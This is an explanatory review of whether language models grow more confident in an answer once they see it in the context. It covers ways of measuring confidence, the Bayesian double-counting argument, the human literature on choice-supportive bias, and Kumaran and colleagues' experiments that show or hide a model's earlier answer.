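# Does seeing its own earlier answer inflate a language model's confidence in it?

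## What the question means and how a model's confidence is measured

A large language model is a program that continues a text by computing a probability for each possible next piece, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. After the first exchange in a conversation, the text that the model continues includes its own earlier replies. If a user responds to an answer with "are you sure?", the model has to assess that answer with the answer itself in its input. The same thing happens when a developer asks a model to check its work, or when an agent (a model that carries out a long task in many steps) rereads its earlier notes.

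Seeing its own earlier answer may make a language model more confident in it. Psychologists have long described a similar tendency in people, called choice-supportive bias, to judge or remember an option more favourably because they chose it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) applied the term to language models in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. Relevant new information should change a model's confidence, so a rise after the model has answered counts as confidence inflation only if no new information justifies it. Applying this definition requires knowing what information the model has when it sees its answer again and how its confidence is measured.

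### How an earlier answer comes back

The services that developers use to reach these models generally keep no memory of a conversation between requests. According to *Multi-round Conversation*, a guide from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, the developer's program has to send the entire history with every new message. OpenAI's *Conversation state* also describes each request as independent and stateless, though OpenAI offers ways to manage the history for the developer. Users of a chat app don't see this happening, but the model has access to its earlier answer only because the new request includes it.

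A model's context window is all the text it can refer to while it writes. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a working memory and explains that each response becomes part of the input for the next turn. Most current Claude models have room for a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so an answer from fifty turns ago is usually still there word for word. If the conversation outgrows the window, the developer can have the service summarise the older parts, and the answer may then remain only as a line in the summary.

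Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat template converts a list of messages into a single sequence of tokens, with special markers that show where the user's and assistant's turns begin and end. These markers are a convention and vary between models. Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used library for running open models, gives the example of two chat models built on the same base model that mark turns differently. The assistant marker doesn't prove that the model wrote the words after it, because developers routinely write the opening of a reply themselves and let the model continue. An experimenter can likewise put a wrong answer in the assistant turn, or move the model's real answer into the user turn. The model can then use only the marker, the wording and the rest of the conversation to tell who wrote the answer.

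Reasoning models write out their working before they reply, usually hidden from the user, and they may or may not see that working again along with their answer. OpenAI (2025) gives an example in its instructions for the open-weight gpt-oss models. A user asks for 2 + 2, and the model writes in its working that this is simple arithmetic, then answers 4. If the user then asks about 9 / 2, the developer should send back the first question and answer but leave out the working, unless the model called an outside tool during its reasoning. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* sets the same rule, with a similar exception, for the company's V4 models.

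Other recent models keep their reasoning from earlier turns. Anthropic retains it by default from Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards, and strips it on older Opus and Sonnet models. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI also began passing earlier reasoning to the model by default, if it is available. But OpenAI drops the reasoning when a conversation moves to a different family of models, and Anthropic requires some customers who edit earlier messages to either drop the affected reasoning or get an error. So two conversations that look identical to the user can differ in whether the model can see the reasoning behind its answer or only the answer, which matters a good deal for what counts as inflation.

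### Reading a model's confidence

The most direct measure uses the probabilities that the model computes anyway. Kumaran and colleagues asked questions such as the latitude of Ban Pa Sak, with a) 16.8 and b) 25.3 as the options, and required a reply in a fixed form, "My answer is:" followed by a letter. At the point where the letter comes, the model has a raw score for "a" and one for "b". A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

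confidence in b = exp(score of b / τ) / [exp(score of a / τ) + exp(score of b / τ)]

The constant τ, called the temperature, corrects for scores that are too extreme. For Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, the best value was 3.3. If b's score is 2.8 points higher than a's, the formula gives 0.94 without the correction and 0.70 with it. The method needs access to the raw scores, which some companies withhold, and it works much better for one-token answers than for essays.

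A second measure, P(True), is the probability the model gives to the word "true" when asked whether a proposed answer to a question is correct. The third, verbal confidence, is the model's own statement of how sure it is. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses two versions of it. One asks for a percentage. The other offers seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", spaced evenly from 0 to 1, so that "somewhat high" counts as 0.67. Verbal confidence works on any model and any kind of answer. But a stated number is itself generated text, and it may follow the model's tendency to stand by an answer more closely than the answer's chance of being right.

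These measures differ in when one can take them. Token probabilities exist before any answer is on the page. P(True) needs an answer to ask about, so a P(True) reading always comes with the answer in view, and on its own it cannot reveal what the view contributes. Verbal confidence can go either way. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, a method for training models to report confidence twice, write the two readings as different conditional probabilities:

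before reasoning: P(correct | question)

after answering: P(correct | question, reasoning, answer)

Confidence before answering is a forecast of the model's success rate. If the model would solve a problem in six attempts out of ten, this confidence should be 0.60. Confidence after answering concerns one particular attempt, and it should be high when the working came out cleanly and low when it didn't. A gap between the two on a single question is therefore not evidence of bias. But if both are calibrated, confidence after answering, averaged over all the attempts the model might make, must equal confidence before answering. If confidence is higher after answering on average across a whole test, at least one of the two readings is wrong, although the gap alone does not show which.

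### Scoring the readings

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and find the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.80 and 65 of them are right, its calibration error is 0.15.

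A confidence measure can have a low calibration error and still be useless, as Finlay and colleagues point out. A model that is right on 70% of questions and reports 0.70 every time has an error of zero, but nobody can tell from its reports which answers to check. The Brier score, the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is harder to keep low this way. A confidence of 0.90 adds a squared distance of 0.01 to the average if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. AUROC measures only discrimination, regardless of the level of confidence. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. If the right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.7 and 0.5, three of the four possible pairs are in the correct order and the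 AUROC is 0.75. After the temperature correction, Kumaran and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.09, a Brier score of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.88 for Gemma 3 12B on 40,000 latitude questions.

If a perfectly calibrated model adds 0.10 to every confidence when it sees its earlier answer, its calibration error rises from 0 to 0.10 and its Brier score worsens by 0.01, the square of the shift. Its AUROC stays the same because the order of the answers is unchanged, so a study that reports only AUROC could miss the inflation. If the increase brings many confidences to the maximum of 1, however, those answers become tied and AUROC falls too. If a model starts out underconfident, the same increase improves its calibration error even though the model has learned nothing about the questions. A better score after the answer appears therefore does not prove that the increase was justified.

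Overconfidence is also different from inflation, because a model can be badly overconfident from the start and not become more so when it sees its own answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open-weight models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and read token probabilities before any answer was in the context. The calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.07 in its base form, 0.12 after instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) and 0.17 once the researchers also applied the chat template. On average over the six models, instruction tuning added 13 points to the error and the template added almost 3 more. Seeing an earlier answer can't have caused any of this error, since the context didn't contain one.

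Calibration errors from different tests are not always comparable either. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured P(True) and verbal confidence, they asked for the model's confidence in each of the four options separately, and three of the four are wrong. A model that gave 96% every time would have a calibration error of 0.71 on such a test, however many questions it could answer. Gemma 3 4B scored 0.71 when asked for percentages through the chat template. This score shows that the model gives high confidence to nearly any option, but it is poor evidence of how often the model's own chosen answer is wrong.

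### Four effects that look alike

Say the model has answered b to the latitude question and later declines to change its mind. Several different things could lie behind that.

A model's confidence in answer b may rise just because the letter b is in the context. Language models continue text, so they might favor whatever the text already contains, no matter who put it there. To test for this, an experimenter compares trials in which the answer is visible with trials in which a placeholder replaces it.

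A model's confidence may also depend on who appears to have written the answer. Experiments test this by keeping the words the same and changing only their apparent source, either by moving the answer from the assistant turn to the user turn or by crediting it to another model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call it ownership bias when a model is more confident in an answer placed in the assistant turn than in the same answer placed in the user turn. The experiments require only that the marked source changes the model's computation, not that the model "believes" the answer is its own.

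A model judging longer answers may favour prose that resembles what it would have written, even with no label on it and no memory of having produced it. This can inflate the score of its own essay, or equally that of an essay by a different model that writes in a similar style. A one-letter answer has almost no style, so experiments with multiple-choice questions largely avoid this problem, but they also can't be used to measure how large it is.

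Failing to correct a mistake is a behavior rather than a level of confidence. Overconfidence is one possible cause, but the model may also be unable to find the error, or able to find it but not prompted to look. In both of those cases, its confidence could be reasonable given what it has worked out. A model can also become more confident in an answer and still abandon it as soon as someone objects.

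The distinctions matter because remedies differ in what they remove. Handing an essay to the same model in a new session removes the label of authorship, but the text is still in view and still in the model's style. Deleting the answer and asking the question again removes all three, but also discards any good work in the first attempt.

### When a rise is unjustified

Suppose a calibrated model gives option b a probability of 0.70 and answers b. The next turn shows it the line "my answer is b", followed by a request for its final answer. How confident should it now be in b?

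If the model can recompute the judgement that gave 0.70, its confidence after seeing its earlier answer should still be 0.70. The line showing that answer adds only that a system with identical knowledge preferred b, which the model has already found by recomputing.

Suppose that the model instead treats the line as the word of an outside adviser who is right 70% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the starting probability of each option by the chance of hearing this advice if that option were correct. Option b gets 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 and option a gets 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, so the new confidence in b is

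0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.84.

The formula is valid when the adviser is independent. Kumaran and colleagues use it to calculate how much a model's confidence should change when a second model of known accuracy agrees with it, and they hold that without advice the starting confidence should stay the same. Applying the formula to the model's own earlier answer is a mistake because that answer isn't independent. The 0.70 already reflects all the model's information about the town, so the multiplication counts that information twice. If the model did this each time it reread its answer, its confidence would rise from 0.70 to 0.84 and then to 0.93 without any new information.

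If an adviser is exactly as reliable as the model's own confidence, one round of this double counting can raise that confidence by at most about 0.15, when it starts near 0.75. That is smaller than the average rise of 0.21 that Kumaran and colleagues measured in Gemma 3 12B.

### When a rise is warranted

The argument rests on the words "can recompute", and there are ordinary situations in which the model can't.

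In one case, the earlier answer came from long reasoning that has since dropped out of the context, so the model now has the question and the answer but not the working. Finlay and colleagues have no formula for this case, because their model reports its second number while the reasoning is still there. Suppose the visible answer is b, a snap judgement gives b a probability of 0.60, and answers reached by long reasoning on similar questions are right 85% of the time. The model's confidence in b should then move to about 0.85. It shouldn't combine the two numbers as if they were independent, which would give 0.89, because the long reasoning presumably took in whatever the snap judgement picks up. By the same logic, if the visible answer had been a, confidence in b should fall to about 0.15.

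Kumaran and colleagues suggest that visible answers serve models as "proxies for the underlying evidence". Relying on a proxy is sensible when the evidence is gone, but it is the double counting described above when the model can still use the evidence. The context may not show which case applies, since "my answer is b" reads the same whether it followed three pages of algebra or a guess. A model may well learn in training how reliable its past answers are on average and apply that average to all of them, in which case it would be right to rely on the reasoned answers but not on the guesses.

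The other situation is noisy recomputation. If a model's judgement varies from one reading to the next, the earlier answer is a second reading and adds a little information. How much confidence should rise when the two answers match depends on how often the readings disagree. Suppose a model goes through 100 two-option questions twice, favours the right option on 70 of them each time, and favours different options on the two passes for 18 of the questions. Exactly one pass is right on each of those 18, and since both passes have the same total, each is right on 9. That leaves 61 right answers among the 82 questions on which the passes agree, or 74%. Seeing that the earlier answer matches the fresh one therefore justifies raising confidence from 0.70 to 0.74, and seeing a conflict justifies lowering it to 0.50. If the model's judgement didn't vary, confidence should stay at 0.70. It should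 reach the full 0.84 only if the passes disagree on 42 questions, as they would if their errors were unrelated.

Kumaran and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o changed its answer in 35.2% of trials when its first answer was hidden and it received no advice. The calculation needs a measure of how far the model's probability moves between readings, which a count of changed answers does not give. The researchers attribute such changes partly to sampling, the element of chance in how a model picks its words, and sampling can produce different answers even when the model's judgement stays the same. A model that holds a steady probability of 0.70 for one of two answers, and draws its answer accordingly, will contradict itself in 42% of pairs of draws. In that case, seeing the earlier answer justifies no rise in confidence, because the answer was drawn from a probability the model can compute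 again.

Either way, the model should still change its answer sometimes when it is shown the one it gave earlier. If the two readings are equally good and they conflict, its confidence should be near 0.50 and it should change its answer fairly often. If its confidence stays at 0.70 and it draws each answer at random with that probability, its second answer should differ from its first in about four trials out of ten. GPT-4o, shown its answer and given no advice, changed it in 0.7% of trials.

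## Human experiments on confidence after a choice

Psychologists have also worried about people counting one judgement twice, and have tested them for choice-supportive bias since the 1950s. Their experiments had problems that can also affect tests of models. Most of the early experiments measured liking, which has no right answer to check against. Later ones asked people about probabilities, memories and what they had just seen.

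### Ratings before and after a choice

*Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (Brehm, 1956) tested a prediction of cognitive dissonance theory, which the psychologist Leon Festinger had recently proposed. According to the theory, people feel discomfort when they know of reasons against something they have done, and they reduce it by changing what they think. Someone who chooses a toaster over a desk lamp gives up the lamp's good features, so the theory predicts that they will come to like the toaster more and the lamp less.

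Brehm had 225 women students at the University of Minnesota rate eight household articles on an eight-point scale. Most then chose one of two articles as payment, and all rated the full set again. Students who had rated the two objects nearly equal raised their rating of the chosen one by 0.26 points and lowered the other by 0.66, a total change of 0.92. These figures allow for the tendency of extreme ratings to drift toward the middle. When the objects had started two or three points apart, the total was 0.62, which was not significantly smaller. The difference was larger among students who read invented research reports about the two objects between the ratings, with totals of 0.79 for objects that started nearly equal and 0.11 for those that started further apart.

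To test whether people simply like what they own, Brehm gave 30 students an object without offering a choice, and their corrected ratings of it did not change. He also excluded 48 students who had chosen the object they rated lower. He wrote in a footnote that excluding them could not account for the main result, but the exclusion mattered a good deal.

Psychologists call this rate, choose, rate procedure the free-choice paradigm. It measures how much people want a thing rather than how likely they think they are to be right. Knox and Inkster (1968), in *Postdecision Dissonance at Post Time*, measured something closer to confidence at a racetrack in Vancouver. They asked people how good a chance their horse had, 69 of them in the half-minute before placing a two-dollar bet and 72 others a few seconds after placing one. On a scale from 1 to 7, the median answer was 3.48 before the bet and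 4.81 after it, though nothing about the horses had changed.

Two studies replicated the finding in similar settings. Walker, Arrowood and Younger (1977), in *Postdecision Dissonance at the Fair*, found it among visitors to the Canadian National Exhibition who were about to play a game of chance or had just committed to one. Stevick, Martin and Showalter (1991), in *Importance of Decision and Postdecision Dissonance*, found it among 129 bettors in Charleston, West Virginia. They also expected people who bet more than five dollars to be more confident than those who bet less, because more was at stake, but found no significant relationship.

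Knox and Inkster questioned different people before and after the bet, so no one had an earlier rating to be consistent with. But bettors with doubts could still leave the queue or switch horses before betting, so the people interviewed afterwards were those who had gone through with their bets. It is unclear how much of the 1.33-point gap this could explain.

It is also unclear whether the bet itself causes all of the rise in confidence. In *The Effects of Coherence-Based Reasoning on Betting Decisions* (Brownstein, 2003), people rated the horses in a simulated race three times before betting and once after. Ratings of the horse they eventually bet on rose over the first three ratings, even among people who did not expect to bet, and rose again after the bet. Some of the early rise may be a selection effect. If opinions change at random and people bet on whichever horse they end up rating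 highest, that horse's ratings will on average have risen before the bet. Random changes would not produce the further rise after the bet, though.

In a game of pure chance, a choice carries no information about the outcome. *Opioidergic and dopaminergic manipulation of gambling tendencies*, a study of male recreational gamblers, compared rounds in which the player picked the play icon with rounds in which a computer picked it. The men rated their chances of winning higher when they picked the icon themselves.

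### How ratings can spread when preferences stay put

*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) showed that the free-choice paradigm would produce Brehm's result even if choosing did not change anyone's preferences. They assumed only that ratings reflect preferences imperfectly and that preferences at least partly guide choices.

Suppose 100 people all rate object A one point above object B, but 75 of them really like A two points more than B, and the other 25 like B two points more than A. The ratings are right on average, since 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1, but wrong for each person. Everyone then chooses the object they really prefer and reports their real preferences on the second rating.

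The 75 people who chose A had rated it one point ahead of B and now rate it two points ahead, a spread of 1 point in favour of the chosen object. The 25 who chose B had rated it one point behind A and now rate it two points ahead, a spread of 3. The average spread is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 points, even though nobody changed their mind. The choice and the second rating both reflect something about people's preferences that the first rating missed.

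Brehm's way of handling the data has the same problem. If the experimenter drops the 25 people who "reversed" their first rating, the remaining 75 show a spread of 1. A control group of 100 similar people who rate twice without choosing will show an average change of zero, because it still includes 25 such people. The difference between the groups then looks like an effect of choice, but it comes from removing those people from only one group.

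The general proof has the same structure. Let d be the first gap, A's rating minus B's, with A ahead. If preferences are stable and ratings are unbiased, the second gap must also average d over everyone:

(share choosing A) × (A-choosers' second gap) + (share choosing B) × (B-choosers' second gap) = d

People who choose A like it more, relative to B, than people who choose B do, so the A-choosers' average second gap is larger. Since the weighted average of the two groups' gaps is d, the A-choosers' average must be above d and the B-choosers' below it. In both groups the gap has shifted in favor of the chosen option, which counts as spreading.

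Chen and Risen apply this reasoning to an experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007) with four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. A child who seemed to like three stickers equally chose between two of them, then between the rejected one and the third. Children took the rejected sticker 37% of the time, against 53% in a control group that had made no first choice. Egan, Santos and Bloom interpreted this as children liking a sticker less after rejecting it. But a rate near 33% should be expected even if preferences don't change, because three stickers can be ranked in six orders, the first choice rules out three of them, and the rejected sticker beats the third sticker in only one of the remaining three.

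Chen and Risen measured the artefact directly. They had 80 people rank fifteen art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made the choice before the second ranking, and half made it afterwards. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places in the group that chose before the second ranking and by 1.75 places in the group that chose afterwards, which was not significantly less. The traditional analysis, which drops reversals from only one group, would have appeared to show dissonance in the same data (p = 0.046).

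A second study, with 100 people, let participants keep the print they chose, to make the effect more likely to appear. The spread was 1.94 places in the usual order and 0.94 when the choice came last. The difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

The same error can occur when researchers measure a language model's confidence twice and group the measurements by its answer. If the first measurement is noisy and the answer contains information that the measurement missed, measured confidence in the chosen option will rise on average whether or not the model sees what it chose. Comparing trials where the model sees its answer with trials where the answer is hidden avoids this problem, because the measurements are grouped the same way in both.

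### What remains once the artefact is gone

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the experiment with artificial participants whose true preferences never changed. Random noise in the ratings was enough to produce a lot of spreading after hard choices and almost none after easy ones, because an easy choice reveals little that the ratings had not already shown. Dissonance researchers had taken this same contrast as support for their theory.

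They then reviewed the proposed fixes. In Chen and Risen's, a control group makes the choice last, and the experimenter subtracts that group's spread. Another is blind choice, in which the choice cannot reveal a preference. In an experiment by Sharot and colleagues, people believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations flashed for two milliseconds, but the flash contained only nonsense strings. Participants still came to like the destinations they thought they had picked, and showed no such change when a computer made the choice.

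Izuma and Murayama pooled four effect sizes from studies with adequate controls and found an average effect of d = 0.26, where d is the difference divided by the standard deviation. An earlier meta-analysis of conventional experiments had found 0.61. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 studies free of the artefact, with 2,191 participants. They found d = 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and no sign that selective publication explained it.

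Careful tests disagree on whether choosing an option changes people's preference for it. Alós-Ferrer and Granic, in *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021), ran a large pre-registered online experiment on decisions under risk and found no support for an effect of mere choice. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* also found no effect in an experiment that required participants to compare the items explicitly.

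Studies of elections have also had mixed results. Voters and non-voters hold different opinions to begin with, so Mullainathan and Washington, in *Sticking with Your Vote*, compared Americans just above and below the voting age. Two years after a presidential election, opinions of the president were more polarised among twenty-year-olds, who had just been old enough to vote, than among nineteen-year-olds, who had not. Elinder (2009), in *Correcting Mistakes*, used the same age limit in Sweden and the United States, with attitudes measured just before elections, and found no effect of having been eligible.

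On balance, the effect in people looks real but considerably smaller than fifty years of textbook experiments suggested. The main evidence for it is Enisman and colleagues' pooled estimate. The null results suggest that the effect may depend on what people are choosing between.

### Memory follows the choice people think they made

The bias may come from having weighed the options and decided, or from believing afterwards that one did. For a language model, the first corresponds to producing an answer and the second to finding one in the assistant turn. Research on memory has come closest to separating these two explanations in people.

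Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000), in *Misremembrance of Options Past*, asked people to choose between two options, such as two job candidates, each with a list of good and bad features. Later the participants saw the features again, mixed with new ones, and said which option each belonged to. They tended to attribute the good features to the option they had chosen and the bad ones to the option they had rejected. Much of the later literature on this effect, called choice-supportive bias, builds on this study.

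This could still result from the original deliberation, since a person who noticed one candidate's strengths would be more likely both to choose that candidate and to remember those strengths. Henkel and Mather (2007), in *Memory Attributions for Choices*, therefore studied people who were wrong about what they had chosen. Their memories favoured the option they believed they had chosen over the one they had actually chosen. But people might have inferred their choice from what they remembered, so the researchers also misinformed some participants about their earlier choice. These participants' memories also favoured the option they had been told they chose. The original deliberation cannot explain this result, because the false belief came from the experimenters.

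In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to pass them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. Even on a generous count, participants detected about a quarter of the swaps. In the rest they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by citing features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

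People can fail to notice a swap without changing their preference. But when the same researchers later had people choose again from the same pairs, participants picked the originally rejected face more often and rated it more attractive when it appeared by itself. Chen and Risen's artefact would have the opposite effect here, because the first choice revealed a preference for the other face, so this is some of the best evidence that a false belief about one's choice can change one's judgement. Writing a wrong answer into a model's assistant turn is similar, except that the model has no memory of the original choice.

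### Staying consistent with a first judgement

Liking is hard to measure, so a task with a right answer is useful. In *A New Perceptual Illusion Reveals Mechanisms of Sensory Decoding*, Jazayeri and Movshon (2007) showed people a cloud of moving dots beside a reference mark. The participants first said whether the dots were moving clockwise or anticlockwise of the mark. On some trials they then set a pointer to the exact direction. They set it too far from the mark, on the side they had just named.

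Jazayeri and Movshon proposed that the decision and the exaggerated estimate have a common cause, rather than the decision causing the exaggeration. Neurons tuned to directions somewhat away from the mark are the most useful for telling one side from the other. In their account, observers give these neurons extra weight for the first question and keep the same weighting for the second.

Stocker and Simoncelli (2007) offered a different explanation in *A Bayesian Model of Conditioned Perception*. Their observer answers the first question and then treats the answer as settled. The two ways of estimating the direction differ in a single condition:

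ordinary estimate: average direction, given the signal

self-consistent estimate: average direction, given the signal and given that the first answer was right

Suppose that, given the signal, the possible directions follow a bell curve centred 2° clockwise of the mark, with a standard deviation of 4°. The best estimate is 2° clockwise, and the chance that the motion was clockwise is 69%. An observer who answers "clockwise" and then ignores the 31% chance that it was counterclockwise averages only the clockwise directions and reports about 4°. This makes the estimate less accurate but keeps it consistent with the answer.

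If the model were literally true, observers would also be certain that they had answered correctly, because they would have ruled out every possibility in which the answer was wrong. But people asked for their confidence after such judgements are often far from certain, so self-consistency seems to explain the follow-up estimate better than it explains confidence.

A first answer can also change how much later evidence counts. Talluri and colleagues (2018), in *Confirmation Bias Through Selective Overweighting of Choice-Consistent Evidence*, showed participants two clouds of moving dots, one after the other. Participants judged which side of a reference line the first cloud's motion was on, then estimated the average direction of both clouds after seeing the second. The second cloud influenced the estimate more when it agreed with the first judgement than when it disagreed. The pattern was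 the same in a task with numbers instead of dots. This could inflate confidence without a jump at the moment of answering, because people would learn less than they should from evidence against their answer. An experiment that measures confidence immediately after the answer, with no new information, would miss this effect.

### One's own action as evidence

*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) describes conditions under which a rise in confidence after answering is good reasoning, not the mistake it has looked like so far. The theory bears directly on how to interpret Kumaran and colleagues' work on language models, which Fleming also worked on.

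In a first-order model, one internal signal determines both what a person answers and how confident they are. Fleming and Daw's second-order model has two signals, one that drives the action and one that drives confidence. Both are noisy readings of the same fact, and their errors may be partly shared. The person cannot inspect the signal behind the action, but does know what the action was. An action is then evidence about a hidden judgement, much as another person's action would be. Bayes' rule gives:

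odds that the answer is right = odds from the confidence signal × P(giving this answer | confidence signal, answer right) / P(giving this answer | confidence signal, answer wrong)

How much evidence the action adds depends on how strongly the errors in the two signals are correlated. If the errors are unrelated, the action counts in full, like the independent adviser's opinion in the earlier worked example. If the two signals are identical, the last factor is 1 and confidence should not change. People presumably fall somewhere in between.

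The second-order model also explains how people can press a key and know at once that it was the wrong one, which the first-order model cannot. The first-order model has a single signal, so the answer always agrees with the evidence behind the confidence rating, and confidence in a choice between two options cannot fall below one half. Confidence can fall below one half in the second-order model because it has two signals.

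Some evidence from brain stimulation suggests that action affects confidence. In *Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence*, Fleming and colleagues (2015) applied magnetic pulses to the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, while people made visual judgements. Pulses that targeted the response the person had not chosen lowered confidence in correct answers without changing the accuracy of the judgements. This happened even when the pulse came after the response.

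If acting supplies information, confidence should track accuracy better after an answer than before it. Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016) found this in *But I Was So Sure!* Participants worked on anagrams and then said whether a word on the screen was the solution. Some rated their confidence before seeing the word, others after seeing it but before responding, and others after responding. Confidence correlated with accuracy in every group, but more weakly when participants gave the rating before responding.

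This result conflicts with the idea that committing to an answer clouds a person's judgement of it. It is compatible with the racetrack finding, because Siedlecka and colleagues measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whereas Knox and Inkster measured the typical level of confidence. A bettor could become too optimistic about every horse and still get better at telling good bets from bad ones. A simpler possible explanation for Siedlecka and colleagues' result is that people who rate their confidence later have had longer to think and may have noticed a mistake.

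### The missing hidden condition

To isolate the effect of seeing an answer, one would want people who had judged and answered in the normal way and then lost all knowledge of the answer, with everything else about them unchanged. None of these experiments had such a group. Knox and Inkster compared bettors with people who had not yet bet, and Chen and Risen's control group had not yet chosen. Sharot and colleagues' participants believed they had made a choice, but it had no content. Johansson and Hall replaced their participants' real choice with a false one.

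The closest human equivalent to deleting a model's earlier answer is testing people with amnesia. Lieberman and colleagues (2001) gave the free-choice task to amnesic patients, who had very poor memory of which art prints they had picked, and found about as much spreading as in healthy people. This suggests that the effect needs no conscious memory of the choice, but the patients' result could be entirely the artefact, since, as Izuma and Murayama point out, people who have not chosen yet also show spreading. Even with a better control, the result would be hard to interpret, because losing the memory of a choice need not undo other changes that choosing made in the brain. With a language model whose weights stay fixed between requests, the experimenter can delete the answer from the context and leave the rest of the text unchanged.

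## Experiments that show a model its earlier answer or hide it

Kumaran and colleagues recorded a model's answer and its confidence, then asked for a final answer in a second request that contained either the first answer or a placeholder. The placeholder hid the first answer from the model, a condition that the human experiments lacked.

### The two-turn design

The main questions resembled the one about Ban Pa Sak. Each offered the true latitude of a city and a false one about 50% higher or lower. The researchers chose this spacing so that models would get about three in four right. The first request contained only the question. The second repeated the question, followed it with an assistant turn, and ended with a new user message. In the shown condition, the assistant turn read "My answer is b", and the user message said that the model could see its original answer above. In the hidden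 condition, the turn read "My answer is xx", and the message said that xx had replaced the original answer.

The user message also included an answer from an adviser, described as another language model trained on exactly the same dataset, with a known accuracy of between 50% and 100%. The researchers invented this adviser and made its answer agree with the model's first answer, oppose it, or appear as another "xx", which they call neutral advice. They then told the model that it could change its original answer. Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions, which combined two displays, three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy.

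The researchers measured confidence at both turns from token probabilities, with the temperature set to 3.3. In both the shown and hidden conditions, they tracked confidence in the option the model chose first, even if it later switched to the other one. Comparing the two conditions therefore avoids Chen and Risen's artefact.

### What the visible answer changed

Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its earlier answer in 32.5% of trials when that answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was shown. Most of the gap comes from trials with opposing advice, where the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. With neutral advice, Gemma never changed an answer it could see. The rate for hidden answers with neutral advice must have been only about 12%, since agreeing advice led to almost no changes and the three hidden-answer rates average 32.5%.

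Chance in sampling could explain many of the changes in the hidden condition. Gemma draws its answers from its raw scores, which are more extreme than the corrected confidence. With a corrected confidence of 0.70 in b, it would still pick b 94% of the time, and two draws would differ in only 11% of cases. This could also explain why the rate is only 12% for a model that gets a quarter of the questions wrong.

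Confidence is a better measure because it is computed directly from the model's scores and isn't affected by random sampling. In a regression across all conditions, showing the answer had an average effect on confidence of 0.21. To see how much of this was an error, the researchers compared the model with an ideal observer, which starts from the model's first-turn confidence and uses Bayes' rule to update it based only on the advice. The table gives the average difference between the model's final confidence in its first answer and the ideal observer's. Positive numbers mean the model was overconfident.

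| Advice | Earlier answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Hidden | 0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
| Neutral | Shown | 0.210 | 0.144 | 0.136 |
| Agreeing | Hidden | 0.051 | 0.027 | −0.015 |
| Agreeing | Shown | 0.090 | 0.069 | 0.047 |
| Opposing | Hidden | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
| Opposing | Shown | 0.086 | 0.007 | −0.250 |

The clearest case of inflation is Gemma 3 12B with neutral advice. Its confidence rose by 0.21 when it saw its earlier answer, but it never changed an answer in this condition, so its accuracy did not change. Its confidence had been fairly well calibrated at the first turn, so it could not still be well calibrated after the rise.

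The effect of showing the answer averaged 0.21 but varied widely with the kind of advice. The ideal observer's confidence is the same whether or not the answer is visible, so subtracting the hidden score from the shown one gives the effect of the display. For Gemma 3 12B, it was 0.21 with neutral advice, 0.04 with agreeing advice and 0.39 with opposing advice. Agreeing advice had already pushed confidence close to its maximum, which left little room for a further rise. Opposing advice left much more room, and the visible answer cancelled most of the adviser's influence.

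This also explains why Gemma's confidence appears almost reasonable, with a score of 0.086, when the model sees both its own answer and an opposing one. The model gave too much weight to both the adviser and its own answer, and the two errors largely offset each other. Testing only this condition would reveal little wrong with the model's confidence.

### Opposing advice counts for too much

Suppose a model starts with a confidence of 0.80 in b, and an adviser with 70% accuracy says a. The adviser had a 30% chance of saying a if b is correct, and a 70% chance if a is correct. The confidence in b should now be

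(0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

That is a fall of 0.17, and the model should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B changed its confidence in response to opposing advice by an average of 2.58 times the ideal amount. At that rate, confidence in this example would fall from 0.80 to about 0.37, and the model would usually switch its answer to a. If the adviser had said b instead, confidence should have risen to 0.90. Gemma's response to agreeing advice was close to ideal, at 1.10 times the ideal change.

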